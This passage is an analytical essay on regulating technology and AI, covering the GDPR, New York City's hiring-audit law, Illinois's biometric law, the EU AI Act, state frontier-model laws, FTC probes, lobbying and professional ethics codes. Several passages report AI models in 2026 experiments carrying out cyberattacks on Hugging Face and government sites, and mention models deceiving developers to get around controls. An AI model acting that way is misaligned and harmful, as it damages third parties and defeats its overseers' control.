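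The timing also makes it less certain that the GDPR caused the decline, because entry began to fall in the second half of 2017, before the law took effect. Developers may have been anticipating the law, but the study's measures of interest in it, such as searches and posts on developer forums, jumped only around the time it took effect.

A survey of 650 German app developers gives more direct evidence that the GDPR had some effect. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had developed an app and then decided not to launch it. The survey covered developers who had stayed in business, so it may understate the losses. The GDPR probably eliminated many apps, but the figure of one third should be read as the top of a range.

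### What nobody has measured

Apps requested fewer sensitive permissions after the GDPR, such as access to a phone's location or contacts, but Janßen and colleagues found that this decline partly continued an earlier trend. The 32% loss they estimate doesn't establish that the GDPR was a mistake. They describe it as a loss for policymakers to weigh against other objectives, since their method can't capture privacy benefits that consumers don't notice.

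Fewer vendors and fewer permissions are benefits in themselves only if losing control of personal data counts as a harm. No study has shown how much fraud, discrimination or political manipulation the GDPR prevented, or put a convincing value on the privacy it gave people. Researchers can count the apps that vanished, so the law's drawbacks are better measured than its benefits. Readers who rely only on those measurements will tend to conclude that the law failed.

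By April 2022, European authorities had imposed 1,054 fines under the GDPR, worth more than €1.6 billion in total. The average of about €1.5 million is misleading, because a single fine of €225 million on WhatsApp made up about a seventh of the total. The record fine came in 2023, when Ireland's regulator fined Meta, Facebook's parent company, €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States. That was about 1% of Meta's revenue for the previous year, and the law allows up to 4%. These figures don't show how likely a breach is to be punished, because nobody knows how many went unpunished, but 1,054 fines in four years is a small number for a law that applies to almost every organisation in the EU.

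### New York City's law on hiring software

Local Law 144 regulates a much narrower activity than the GDPR, so its effects should be easier to see. Since July 2023, employers in New York City who use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor check the tool each year for bias by race and sex. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

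The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's "impact ratio" is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. As a rule of thumb, American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to report the ratio but doesn't require it to reach 0.8 or any other level. An employer can publish a very low ratio and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although it might be breaking others.

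The law also lets employers decide whether it applies to them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a human decision. Two employers could use the same software and only one would need an audit, depending on how much weight each gives the score, which outsiders can't see.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested what an applicant could find by having 155 Cornell University students search for audits and notices from 391 employers in late 2023, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The students found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

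These numbers are consistent with mass disobedience but don't prove it. An employer with no audit might not use such a tool, might use one and think the law doesn't cover it, or might send the notice only after someone applies. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that the public can't tell a company that broke the law from one that never had to follow it. They wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. That employer did change its behaviour, but nobody knows whether the replacement was fairer.

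The penalties help explain the low numbers. A violation costs $500 to $1,500 a day, so one that lasted all year would cost at most $547,500, though the law doesn't specify whether each applicant counts as a separate violation. Publishing a bad audit could cost an employer far more, because it gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue for discrimination. Some auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Federal enforcement has become less of a threat since April 2025, when an executive order directed agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal outcomes, but applicants can still sue.

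If employers hide their worst results, the published ones should look good. In the 2023 sample they did, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues later collected all 116 audits they could find from July 2023 to November 2024, and 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The two figures conflict less than they seem to, because one audit can report dozens of ratios and needs only one below 0.8 to be counted in the 53%.

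Even the good results may mean little. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose that n known members of a group applied and s of them were selected, while x applicants are of unknown group. If all x belong to this group, its true selection rate lies between

s ÷ (n + x) and (s + x) ÷ (n + x).

If the earlier example also included 50 people of unknown sex, and all of them were women, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 40/150 to 90/150, and their impact ratio anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2. When Gerchick and colleagues applied the same calculation to the real audits, they found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The missing people are unlikely to all belong to one group. If they instead resemble the known applicants, the share is 28%, which is still a lot for audits that some vendors advertised as proof of fairness.

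Some audits had little to do with the employer that posted them. The law lets employers that use the same tool pool their data, and an employer can rely on an audit that contains little or none of its own. When there isn't enough real data, auditors can use test data, and at least one used a random number generator to make up applicants' scores.

Pooling results across jobs can also conceal discrimination. A tool might select 60% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants for one job, and the reverse for another. If each group applies to both jobs in equal numbers, the combined rates are identical and the tool passes. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports a Stanford study that found hiring tools can pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role.

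New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection made little use of its powers to enforce the city's AI hiring law in the law's first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the State Comptroller's audit of that period. The department relied on complaints, but when the auditors rang the city's hotline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department. The department also found only one problem when it reviewed 32 companies' published audits, in which the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems.

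Job applicants rejected by an undisclosed tool don't know it existed, so they have little reason to complain. As of mid-2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action, and with the chance of a fine so close to zero, its size hardly mattered.

The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) tells clients to expect tougher and more sophisticated enforcement from Sam Levine, a former FTC official who became commissioner early this year and has more money and staff than before. Levine can make violators more likely to be caught, but the law still sets no minimum standard of fairness, and it is not yet known whether it has reduced discrimination in hiring. Newer laws aimed at AI developers face some of the same problems of definition and enforcement.

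### Illinois lets people sue

Illinois's 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a company to tell people in writing and get their written consent before it collects a fingerprint, face scan or similar data. Anyone whose rights a company violates under the act can sue for $1,000 per negligent violation or $5,000 per reckless or intentional one, plus legal fees. The state doesn't need an agency to find offenders, because lawyers can earn a great deal by finding them and combining thousands of small claims into a class action.

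This took years to work. Few people sued until 2015, and companies argued that someone who had lost nothing had no case. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags*, which concerned a theme park that had taken a 14-year-old's thumbprint for a season pass. The court held that the violation was enough to sue. Victims therefore don't have to show how the loss of their data harmed them, a difficulty that weakens many privacy cases.

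Facebook paid $650 million to settle a claim by its Illinois users over its use of face recognition to suggest names for people in photographs. Those who filed claims got almost $400 each, compared with an average of $29.42 in the later national settlement over Cambridge Analytica. In November 2021, nine months after a judge approved the Illinois settlement, Facebook announced that it would shut the system down and delete the face templates of more than a billion people around the world. The lawsuit was not the only likely reason, since the company cited public concern and unclear rules, and the FTC's 2019 order also restricted its use of face recognition. Still, the shutdown was a bigger change to a product than any that Local Law 144 is known to have caused.

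Clearview AI, which built a face-recognition database from photographs it copied from the internet, changed its business more directly because of the act. To settle a suit by the American Civil Liberties Union, it agreed in 2022 to stop selling access to the database to most private companies anywhere in the United States. It could still sell to police forces outside Illinois.

Many of the defendants could have obeyed the law cheaply. A large share of the cases involve employers that used fingerprint scanners to record working hours and never asked employees to sign a form. An employer with 1,000 workers risks at least $1 million by skipping this step. Even with a 10% chance of being sued, its expected cost is $100,000, far more than the cost of the paperwork. A company whose revenue depends on collecting data without asking gains much more from breaking the law (a larger G), so a penalty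 that deters an employer may not deter that company.

The act also shows how private enforcement can go too far. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held that White Castle, a hamburger chain, could be liable for each scan of an employee's finger. The company estimated that it might owe more than $17 billion to about 9,500 workers, none of whom had to prove injury. The legislature responded in 2024 by limiting each person to one recovery for repeated scans by the same company. Some firms avoided the state. Sony, for example, would not sell its robot dog, which recognises faces, to people there.

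Plaintiffs can't collect money that a company doesn't have. Clearview was close to being unable to pay a judgment when it faced a separate class action, so in 2025 a judge approved a settlement that offered the class a stake equivalent to 23% of the company. The people whose faces Clearview copied will therefore get more if its business does well.

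## Whether lawmakers can write and keep rules for AI

The legislators who wrote rules for hiring software and fingerprint scanners could already see the practices they were regulating. AI is harder to regulate because what a system can do may change between the first draft of a bill and the final vote. Opponents of regulation doubt that legislatures can keep up. They also expect the industry to gain control of the rules, and warn that rules will stop useful inventions along with harmful ones.

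### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that a technology is easy to change while it is new, but nobody knows yet what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people have built businesses and habits around the technology, which makes it hard to change.

A simple calculation shows what the dilemma turns on. Suppose that an early rule costs E and that dealing with the harm later costs L. The technology has a chance q of turning out harmful, and a rule written early has a chance k of addressing the right harm. Acting early is cheaper on average only if

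E < k × q × L.

If E is $10 million, L is $100 million and q is 50%, the early rule is worth having when k, the chance that legislators pick the right harm, is above 20%. If that chance is only 10%, they would do better to wait. But if the harm would be irreversible or enormous, L is so large that even a poorly aimed rule may be worth its cost. This is one reason people who fear catastrophes from AI want to regulate sooner than people who worry mainly about unfair hiring software.

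Collingridge advised favouring decisions that are easy to correct. In AI policy, that usually means setting broad duties in law and letting officials revise the technical details. Reporting duties and audits also help by giving lawmakers a better idea of which harms to address.

### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal sorted AI systems mainly by use, such as marking exams or scoring credit. Large language models, which became the most prominent kind of AI, fit badly into this scheme because people can use them for almost anything. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, explains that Parliament and the member states' governments added a chapter on general-purpose models before the final text appeared in July 2024.

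They had more trouble with the flexible part of the law. The act sets general requirements for "high-risk" systems and leaves much of the detail to technical standards, which experts can update without a new vote in Parliament. A company that follows the standards is presumed to comply. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies to write the standards by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and another in August 2025. The first standard appeared in October 2026, and the bodies are still working on the rest.

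Companies were therefore about to face duties without the standards that were supposed to explain how to meet them. In May 2026 the EU adopted an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the high-risk duties:

| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First eight banned practices | February 2025 | In force |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | In force |
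| Ban on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Flexible standards postpone the need for technical knowledge, but somebody still has to acquire it. The delay also gave opponents of the duties more time to seek further changes. But the EU added a ban on "nudification" apps in the same amendment, responding to a new harm within a couple of years of passing the original law.

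### Reporting duties in three American states

California, New York and Illinois have chosen a more modest approach. Their laws mainly require developers of the most powerful models to disclose what they are doing about severe risks, and leave most safety decisions to the companies.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers "frontier" models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Developers of these models must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

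New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same two thresholds but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) puts the maximum fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026) highlights the law's main addition, a yearly audit of developers' safety practices by an independent third party, beginning in 2028.

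The computing threshold is easy to check, but it will become outdated. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every eight months, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in two years, and a developer could build it without coming under these laws. California has tried to prepare for this by having a state department recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting in 2027, but the legislature would still have to adopt them.

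New York's definition of a reportable AI incident may already be out of date. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), the RAISE Act covers loss of control of a model when it causes death or bodily injury. Its definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. An AI agent that broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone might fall outside both provisions. California's law also counts some cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if they show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

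Break-ins of this kind happened in the summer of 2026, when, according to *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026), badly designed experiments at AI companies led to cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and on government websites in Australia and the United States. The companies had not released the models involved. MacCarthy and Beier conclude that lawmakers should oversee how companies develop and test AI, as well as what they sell. California's law partly covers this stage by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But the California and New York legislatures passed their bills about a year before these incidents, which did not much resemble the disasters described in the statutes.

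Reports can help regulators write better definitions if the regulators have the staff to learn from them. In September 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul announced the first full-time hire at New York's AI oversight office (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The state's attorney general created a separate AI enforcement unit in November. Outsiders will learn less because incident reports are exempt from New York's public-records law. Confidentiality may make companies more candid, but it also prevents independent researchers from checking what the state does with the information. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests, as a partial solution, that states exchange the confidential reports through a platform financial regulators already use.

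An audit with no minimum standard can let a company continue without changing anything, as New York City's hiring law showed. If the auditors in Illinois mostly check whether developers follow frameworks they wrote themselves, a company with an undemanding framework could pass easily.

The fines are also small. Even if New York caught every first violation, a company that gained more than $1 million from one would still profit, unless bad publicity or lawsuits cancelled out the rest of the gain. By comparison, *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives the maximum fine for a practice banned by the AI Act as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, which is €700 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion.

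It is too early to tell whether any of these laws reduce harm. The New York and Illinois laws are not in force yet. California's has applied for eleven months, and no study has measured its effect on safety. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems take effect in a year, and the Commission has been able to fine the makers of general-purpose models only since August 2026. The Act's first eight bans are the oldest of these rules, but nobody has estimated how much harm they prevented.

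### An old statute applied to AI companies

Regulators can sometimes apply existing law to AI. The Federal Trade Commission Act has prohibited unfair or deceptive business practices since 1938, without mentioning any particular technology. In 2026 the FTC began investigating AI companies under that act. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency opened the investigation in the summer and had subpoenaed both companies by mid-October.

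*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the FTC's demands ran to 50 pages for each company and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic told investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models. If so, an 88-year-old prohibition could affect AI development before most of the new laws do.

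The old statute has limits too. A company that openly admits to weak safeguards is hard to accuse of deception. To prove unfairness, the FTC has to show that the injury to consumers was substantial, that they could not reasonably avoid it, and that benefits did not outweigh it. That may be hard to prove for a break-in at another company. The agency also usually needs an earlier order or a specific statute before it can impose a fine, as the Facebook case showed. The investigation had produced no public finding of wrongdoing by early December.

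A broad power also gives officials more choice about whom to pursue. Anthropic had warned investors that it expected disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi thought the FTC's focus on the company appeared to confirm this. Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying so, and the agency has told other AI companies to testify too. But the concern is reasonable in general, because a vaguer rule is easier to apply to new technology and also easier for a government to use against companies it dislikes.

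### Capture and lobbying

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often want regulation, because governments can do things for them that they can't do for themselves, such as keeping out competitors. Stigler would therefore expect an ordinary political system to produce regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, even without bribery.

The reason is that the gains are concentrated and the losses are spread out. Suppose a rule transfers $200 million a year from 100 million consumers to five companies. Each company gains $40 million and has good reason to hire lobbyists. Each consumer loses $2, too little to justify the time it would take to learn about the rule. Stigler tested the theory on American truck weight limits from the early 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers depended on them and where railways faced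 less competition from them. In Peltzman's later version of the theory, politicians also need votes from the groups that lose, so an industry rarely gets everything it wants.

AI companies and their investors spend a lot on politics. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl estimated in 2025 that the digital industry was spending €151 million a year on lobbying EU institutions. Meta reported spending about $24 million on US federal lobbying in 2024, though this covered much more than AI. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped finance Leading the Future, a new political fund that started with more than $100 million to support candidates opposed to strict AI rules. Anthropic later gave $20 million to an opposing group.

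The effect of lobbying money on the law is harder to show. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which was stricter than SB 53 and would have let the state sue developers whose models caused catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Newsom objected that the bill targeted the largest models regardless of how people used them. SB 53, which he signed a year later, also targets the largest models, so that objection can't fully explain why he vetoed one bill and signed the other. The new bill's lighter duties probably mattered more. But Newsom had also asked a group of experts for advice, and they recommended greater transparency, so lobbying may not have been decisive.

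New York also weakened its AI bill. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and Governor Hochul negotiated these down by 90%. The industry had lobbied for a weaker law, but Hochul also wanted to match California's. Both states still regulated companies, though much less than legislators had first approved.

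Stigler would expect large companies to seek rules that burden smaller rivals. The state laws fit that prediction poorly, because their heaviest duties fall only on companies with revenue above $500 million. Future rules may pose a bigger risk. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) examined recent statements by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and found urgent calls for regulation but few clear rules. Some competitors have objected to these calls, and rivals have reason to worry about who will write the details that the largest companies leave open.

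Regulatory capture is a weaker objection to regulation when the alternative is self-regulation, because a company that can influence a regulator has even more influence over its own ethics board. The theory of capture is more useful as a guide to designing laws. It is a reason for public reporting, independent auditors, a right for victims to sue, and more than one regulator, since an industry would have to win over all of them.

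### Federal attempts to override state laws

The AI industry and its allies in Congress have been trying to end oversight by several regulators. A federal statute can override, or pre-empt, state laws on the same subject. In 2025 Republican leaders tried to stop states from enforcing many AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal from a budget bill. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported another attempt that November. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so the states kept their laws, and Illinois added a new one.

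The proposals in 2026 offered more in return for limiting state laws. A 269-page bipartisan draft in June would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that it would also have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and trade unions and consumer groups opposed it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that an AI safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

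A Senate draft in September went further. It would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block the release of unsafe models, while still overriding state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December.

Supporters of pre-emption say companies can't sensibly follow 50 different sets of rules. That is a serious problem for products like hiring software, where states could define discrimination or consent in conflicting ways. It is less serious for the three frontier laws, because New York and Illinois largely followed California. A company that must report an incident within 15 days in one state and 72 hours in another can meet both requirements by reporting within 72 hours.

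A good federal law would still protect people in states that have done nothing. The value of the exchange depends on what Congress puts in place of the state rules. A power to block dangerous models would be stronger than anything in SB 53, while a freeze with no federal duties would leave the public with less protection than it has now. Dougherty (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* that Pritzker, who signed the Illinois law, blames federal inaction on politicians who are "captive to special interests". That is a political accusation, and the 99–1 vote is some evidence against it.

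### Whether rules stop useful inventions

Vardi answers complaints that regulation hinders innovation by arguing that a ban is meant to prevent some innovation. That argument fits the nine prohibitions listed in the European Commission's *AI Act* well. They include bans on social scoring and on copying faces from the internet to build recognition databases, as Clearview did. Discouraging people from inventing better ways to do such things is part of the bans' purpose.

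The answer is less convincing for high-risk systems. The EU wants companies to keep building software that sorts job applications or assists surgeons, as long as they do it carefully, but the duties add costs to good and bad products alike. Mills reports a Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. The higher figure is about 8% of annual revenue for a start-up that brings in €500,000, but less than 0.01% for a company that brings in €500 million. Costs like these can push small companies out of a market, as the GDPR seems to have done among website vendors. The Digital Omnibus simplifies some duties for smaller organisations, which should help.

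Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the 2026 amendment to the AI Act did far too little and calls its changes "more cosmetic than real". In Raposo's view, the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. Postponing a duty doesn't make it cheaper, and a company deciding today whether to develop a medical product still has to plan for 2028. That is a fair criticism of the delay, but it doesn't show that the duties are excessive. Whether they are depends partly on how much harm they prevent, which nobody can measure before they apply.

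Other opponents of strong regulation object to making rules in advance. The policy analyst Adam Thierer defends "permissionless innovation", under which companies may try new things unless someone can show that those things will do serious harm. Courts and existing laws deal with problems as they arise. The FTC's investigation is roughly how this would work in practice. The approach suits products whose harms are small, reversible and easy to trace to a company that can pay for them. It is much less suited to weapons made with an AI model's help, because a court would hear the case only after people had died.

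Blocking a technology can also lead to deaths, though the victims are harder to identify. If a safer kind of car would prevent 1% of American road deaths, keeping it off the roads for a year would result in about 366 additional deaths at the 2025 rate. Legislators are more likely to hear from the family of someone killed by a new technology than from a family whose relative it would have saved.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take this drawback seriously but do not conclude that governments should regulate less. They expect AI to transform society, but think people and organisations will adapt more slowly than the technology improves. They criticise both people who expect superintelligence to displace existing institutions and people who treat those institutions as fixed. As an example of the second mistake, they cite resistance to self-driving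 cars despite evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers.

Kapoor and colleagues want to reform institutions. AI may discover drugs much faster, for instance, but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and safety risks. They ask whether regulators could make testing faster and more efficient, instead of dropping the trials or accepting the delay. They also want society to become more resilient, so that its safety doesn't depend entirely on making every model behave well or keeping powerful models out of the wrong hands.

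If they are right about the pace of change, Collingridge's dilemma is less severe than it looks, because lawmakers will have some time to observe a technology before everyone depends on it. This is plausible for hospitals, schools and courts. It is less reassuring about the break-ins of summer 2026, which happened during testing, before the public had adopted the models.

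## What makes a professional norm binding

The engineers who designed the tests were best placed to prevent the break-ins of summer 2026, because outsiders knew little about the experiments. Professional norms are attractive mainly because engineers often learn about a risk before anyone else and can act on it without waiting for a legislature. They can also use their judgement in cases that lawmakers didn't foresee. For example, an engineer who takes the public's safety seriously can see that breaking into another company's computers is wrong without consulting New York's definition of a reportable incident.

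Engineers have more discretion than an organisation chart suggests. Gogoll, Zuber and colleagues (2020), in *Ethics in the Software Development Process*, point out that managers decide whether to build a product but have little control over how developers implement it. In their example, a robot that looks after elderly people needs a camera, but its developers may be free to blur the images or avoid storing them. Sometimes engineers have more discretion than anyone intended. When people asked Google to remove information from its search results, at least some of the decisions were effectively made by a software engineer who flagged the request as a bug, without a final review by the legal team.

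Norms can also help employees challenge an employer. According to the Law Gazette, a magazine for English solicitors, the legal profession encourages even its most junior members to question their superiors when something seems wrong. But encouragement does little to help an engineer whose manager can reassign the work the next day. A norm binds people only if breaking it has consequences, or if they have absorbed it so thoroughly that they would follow it anyway.

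### Why medical norms have force

By 2019 at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, and many had chosen principles close to those of medical ethics, such as preventing harm and respecting people's autonomy. Mittelstadt (2019) argued in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that the AI principles came without institutions like those that make doctors follow medical ethics.

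Doctors may disagree about what health is, but they share the aim of putting their patients' interests first. The profession's rules turn this aim into a fiduciary duty, meaning a duty to act in another person's best interests. An engineer who writes hiring software has no patient. The employer who buys the tool wants to fill jobs cheaply, the applicants want a fair chance, and the engineer's own company wants sales. Copying the doctor's duty directly wouldn't solve this, because the engineer's customer is the employer, and the duty would have to protect the applicants, who are most at risk but aren't paying.

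Medicine has also turned some of its worst failures into specific rules. Nazi doctors' experiments on prisoners led to the Nuremberg Code in 1947. The Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men's syphilis untreated, helped bring about the Belmont Report on research ethics in 1978. AI developers come from many disciplines, have no such common history, and may never see the people their systems affect.

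Doctors facing a hard case seldom have to reason from a principle such as "prevent harm", because hospital policies, ethics committees and earlier cases have already narrowed the options. A developer told to be "fair" has much less guidance. New York City's hiring law compares selection rates between groups, but a developer could reasonably think a tool is fair if it predicts each applicant's performance accurately, even when the rates differ.

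The most obvious difference between medicine and computing is the penalty for breaking professional norms. A doctor who breaks the rules can lose the licence to practise, and an injured patient can sue for malpractice. A computing society can expel an engineer, but the engineer can keep working. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) makes the same comparison and asks "on whom" anyone could impose ethical standards, since several countries don't legally recognise software development as a regulated profession.

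Doctors face commercial pressure too, because hospitals must balance their budgets and private companies develop many treatments. Mittelstadt replies that strict regulation protects patients from being sacrificed to profit. This is reasonable, but it weakens the case for norms as an alternative to law, because it means some of what looks like medical ethics is really medical regulation. The comparison also can't show which of medicine's advantages matters most, because medicine has them all at once.

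Other evidence points to enforcement. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) which found that merely having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes made a difference only where organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them.

### What happens to a member who breaks the ACM's code

The ACM adopted a code of ethics in 1972 and revised it in 2018 for the first time since 1992. The current version opens with "Computing professionals' actions change the world" (ACM, 2018). Members are supposed to avoid harm, be honest and fair, and respect privacy.

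Under the ACM's enforcement procedure as of August 2022, anyone reporting a member normally had to do so within 180 days of the violation. The chair of the ethics committee decided whether to pursue the complaint. If an inquiry found a violation and the member rejected the proposed penalty, the case usually went to a hearing before the ACM's governing council, where a penalty needed the votes of three-quarters of all council members. Penalties ranged from a letter of admonishment to expulsion. Wolf, who chaired the ethics committee, reports in the *Annual Report of the Committee on Professional Ethics* that the committee finished updating the procedure in March 2024. Members can now appeal to a separate ACM committee, whereas in 2022 the ACM's president decided appeals alone.

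The ACM handles few cases under its code of ethics. As of 2023, it received five to ten complaints a year under the code, according to an article on its disclosure policy in its magazine, Communications of the ACM. Two to five of these were within the code's scope and had enough evidence to investigate. The society received about 100 complaints a year under its publication policies, which cover offences such as plagiarism.

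The ACM keeps the outcomes of most ethics cases confidential, partly to let offenders reform. It considered disclosing more, but its lawyers warned of a significant risk of defamation claims. Confidentiality is kinder to the people involved, but it keeps other engineers from using past cases to learn what their code requires, as doctors and lawyers often can.

The penalties also affect academics much more than developers in industry. SIGCHI, the ACM's group for researchers who study how people use computers, lists bans on publishing, reviewing, attending events and receiving awards as penalties. A publishing ban could ruin an academic career, but a developer who never publishes could ignore it. The 2022 procedure also allowed the ACM to decline a complaint if a lawsuit or government investigation already covered the matter. That is sensible for a society with limited powers to gather evidence,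 but it lets the ACM stay out of scandals as serious as Cambridge Analytica.

### An experiment with the ACM's code

A code might influence people who never expect to face a penalty, by reminding them what their profession stands for. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested this with 63 students from a third-year software engineering course and 105 American developers with at least five years' experience.

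Each participant imagined having just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers randomly assigned about half to a group that was told the company's culture rested on the ACM's code. This group saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text. The control group was told only that the culture rested on strong ethical standards. Everyone then read 11 short scenarios, many taken from dilemmas that developers had posted on an online forum, and for each chose between two actions or answered "unsure".

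Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference on any vignette, for students or professionals. One vignette resembled a dispute between Waymo and Uber over an engineer who took home code for self-driving cars. Participants had to choose between copying data to a personal drive, so that they could work at home, and staying late at the office:

| Participants | Saw the code | Take the data home | Unsure | Stay late |
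|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Yes | 0 | 2 | 27 |
| Students | No | 1 | 1 | 32 |
| Professionals | Yes | 5 | 3 | 41 |
| Professionals | No | 6 | 3 | 47 |

The code could have helped only a little here, since more than 80% of every group chose to stay late anyway. Answers to other vignettes were more evenly split. The largest gap was in another vignette about intellectual property, where 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose the first option, compared with 50% of those who didn't. By a rough calculation, that gap would be statistically significant if it were the only comparison in the study. But the study made 22 comparisons, and about one of them would be expected to look significant by chance, so McNamara and colleagues applied a stricter test.

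The groups were also small, with 49 and 56 people. If professionals would otherwise split evenly on a question, groups of this size give a good chance of detecting only differences of about 27 percentage points or more. The study would probably have missed the effect of a code that changed the minds of one professional in ten, though an effect of that size could be valuable across a whole industry.

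The experiment measured what people said they would do at an imaginary company that punished nobody, after one brief exposure to a code. Even the control group had heard that the company cared about ethics. The results are therefore good evidence that showing people a code doesn't transform their decisions, but weak evidence about the effects of a code that an employer discusses regularly and enforces.

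A side finding suggests that stories may work better. One vignette asked about building software to evade a test, as Volkswagen did to cheat on diesel emissions. When the researchers later asked whether students recognised any news stories, 19 mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, and none of those 19 would have built the software. The published counts imply that 12 of the other 44 students would have, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p = .013). But the comparison was not randomised, and students who follow such news may already have been more cautious.

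The professionals' answers to the same vignette are more worrying. Only one professional mentioned Volkswagen, and the counts imply that 42 of the 105 would have built the software, including 21 of the 49 who had just seen the ACM's code.

Results from other fields are mixed. McNamara and colleagues modelled their experiment on a 1998 study of business students, which also found no significant effect. They cite one other study with that result and six in which people made fewer unethical decisions when a code existed. Gogoll and colleagues mention a study that interviewed 57 people in business and concluded that fewer than half of codes influenced behaviour. In 2020, Gogoll and colleagues thought the question was still open.

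### Codes that are too vague to follow

Gogoll and colleagues think codes would fail as guides even if every engineer read them closely. Most codes list values such as privacy and transparency, which are too general to determine what an engineer should do in a particular case. The values also conflict. A team designing an app that tracks people's location may at first find changes that improve both, but eventually it can get more of one only by giving up some of the other. The right balance depends on what the tracking is for. Many people would accept close tracking of professional athletes to catch doping, but not of drivers using a navigation app.

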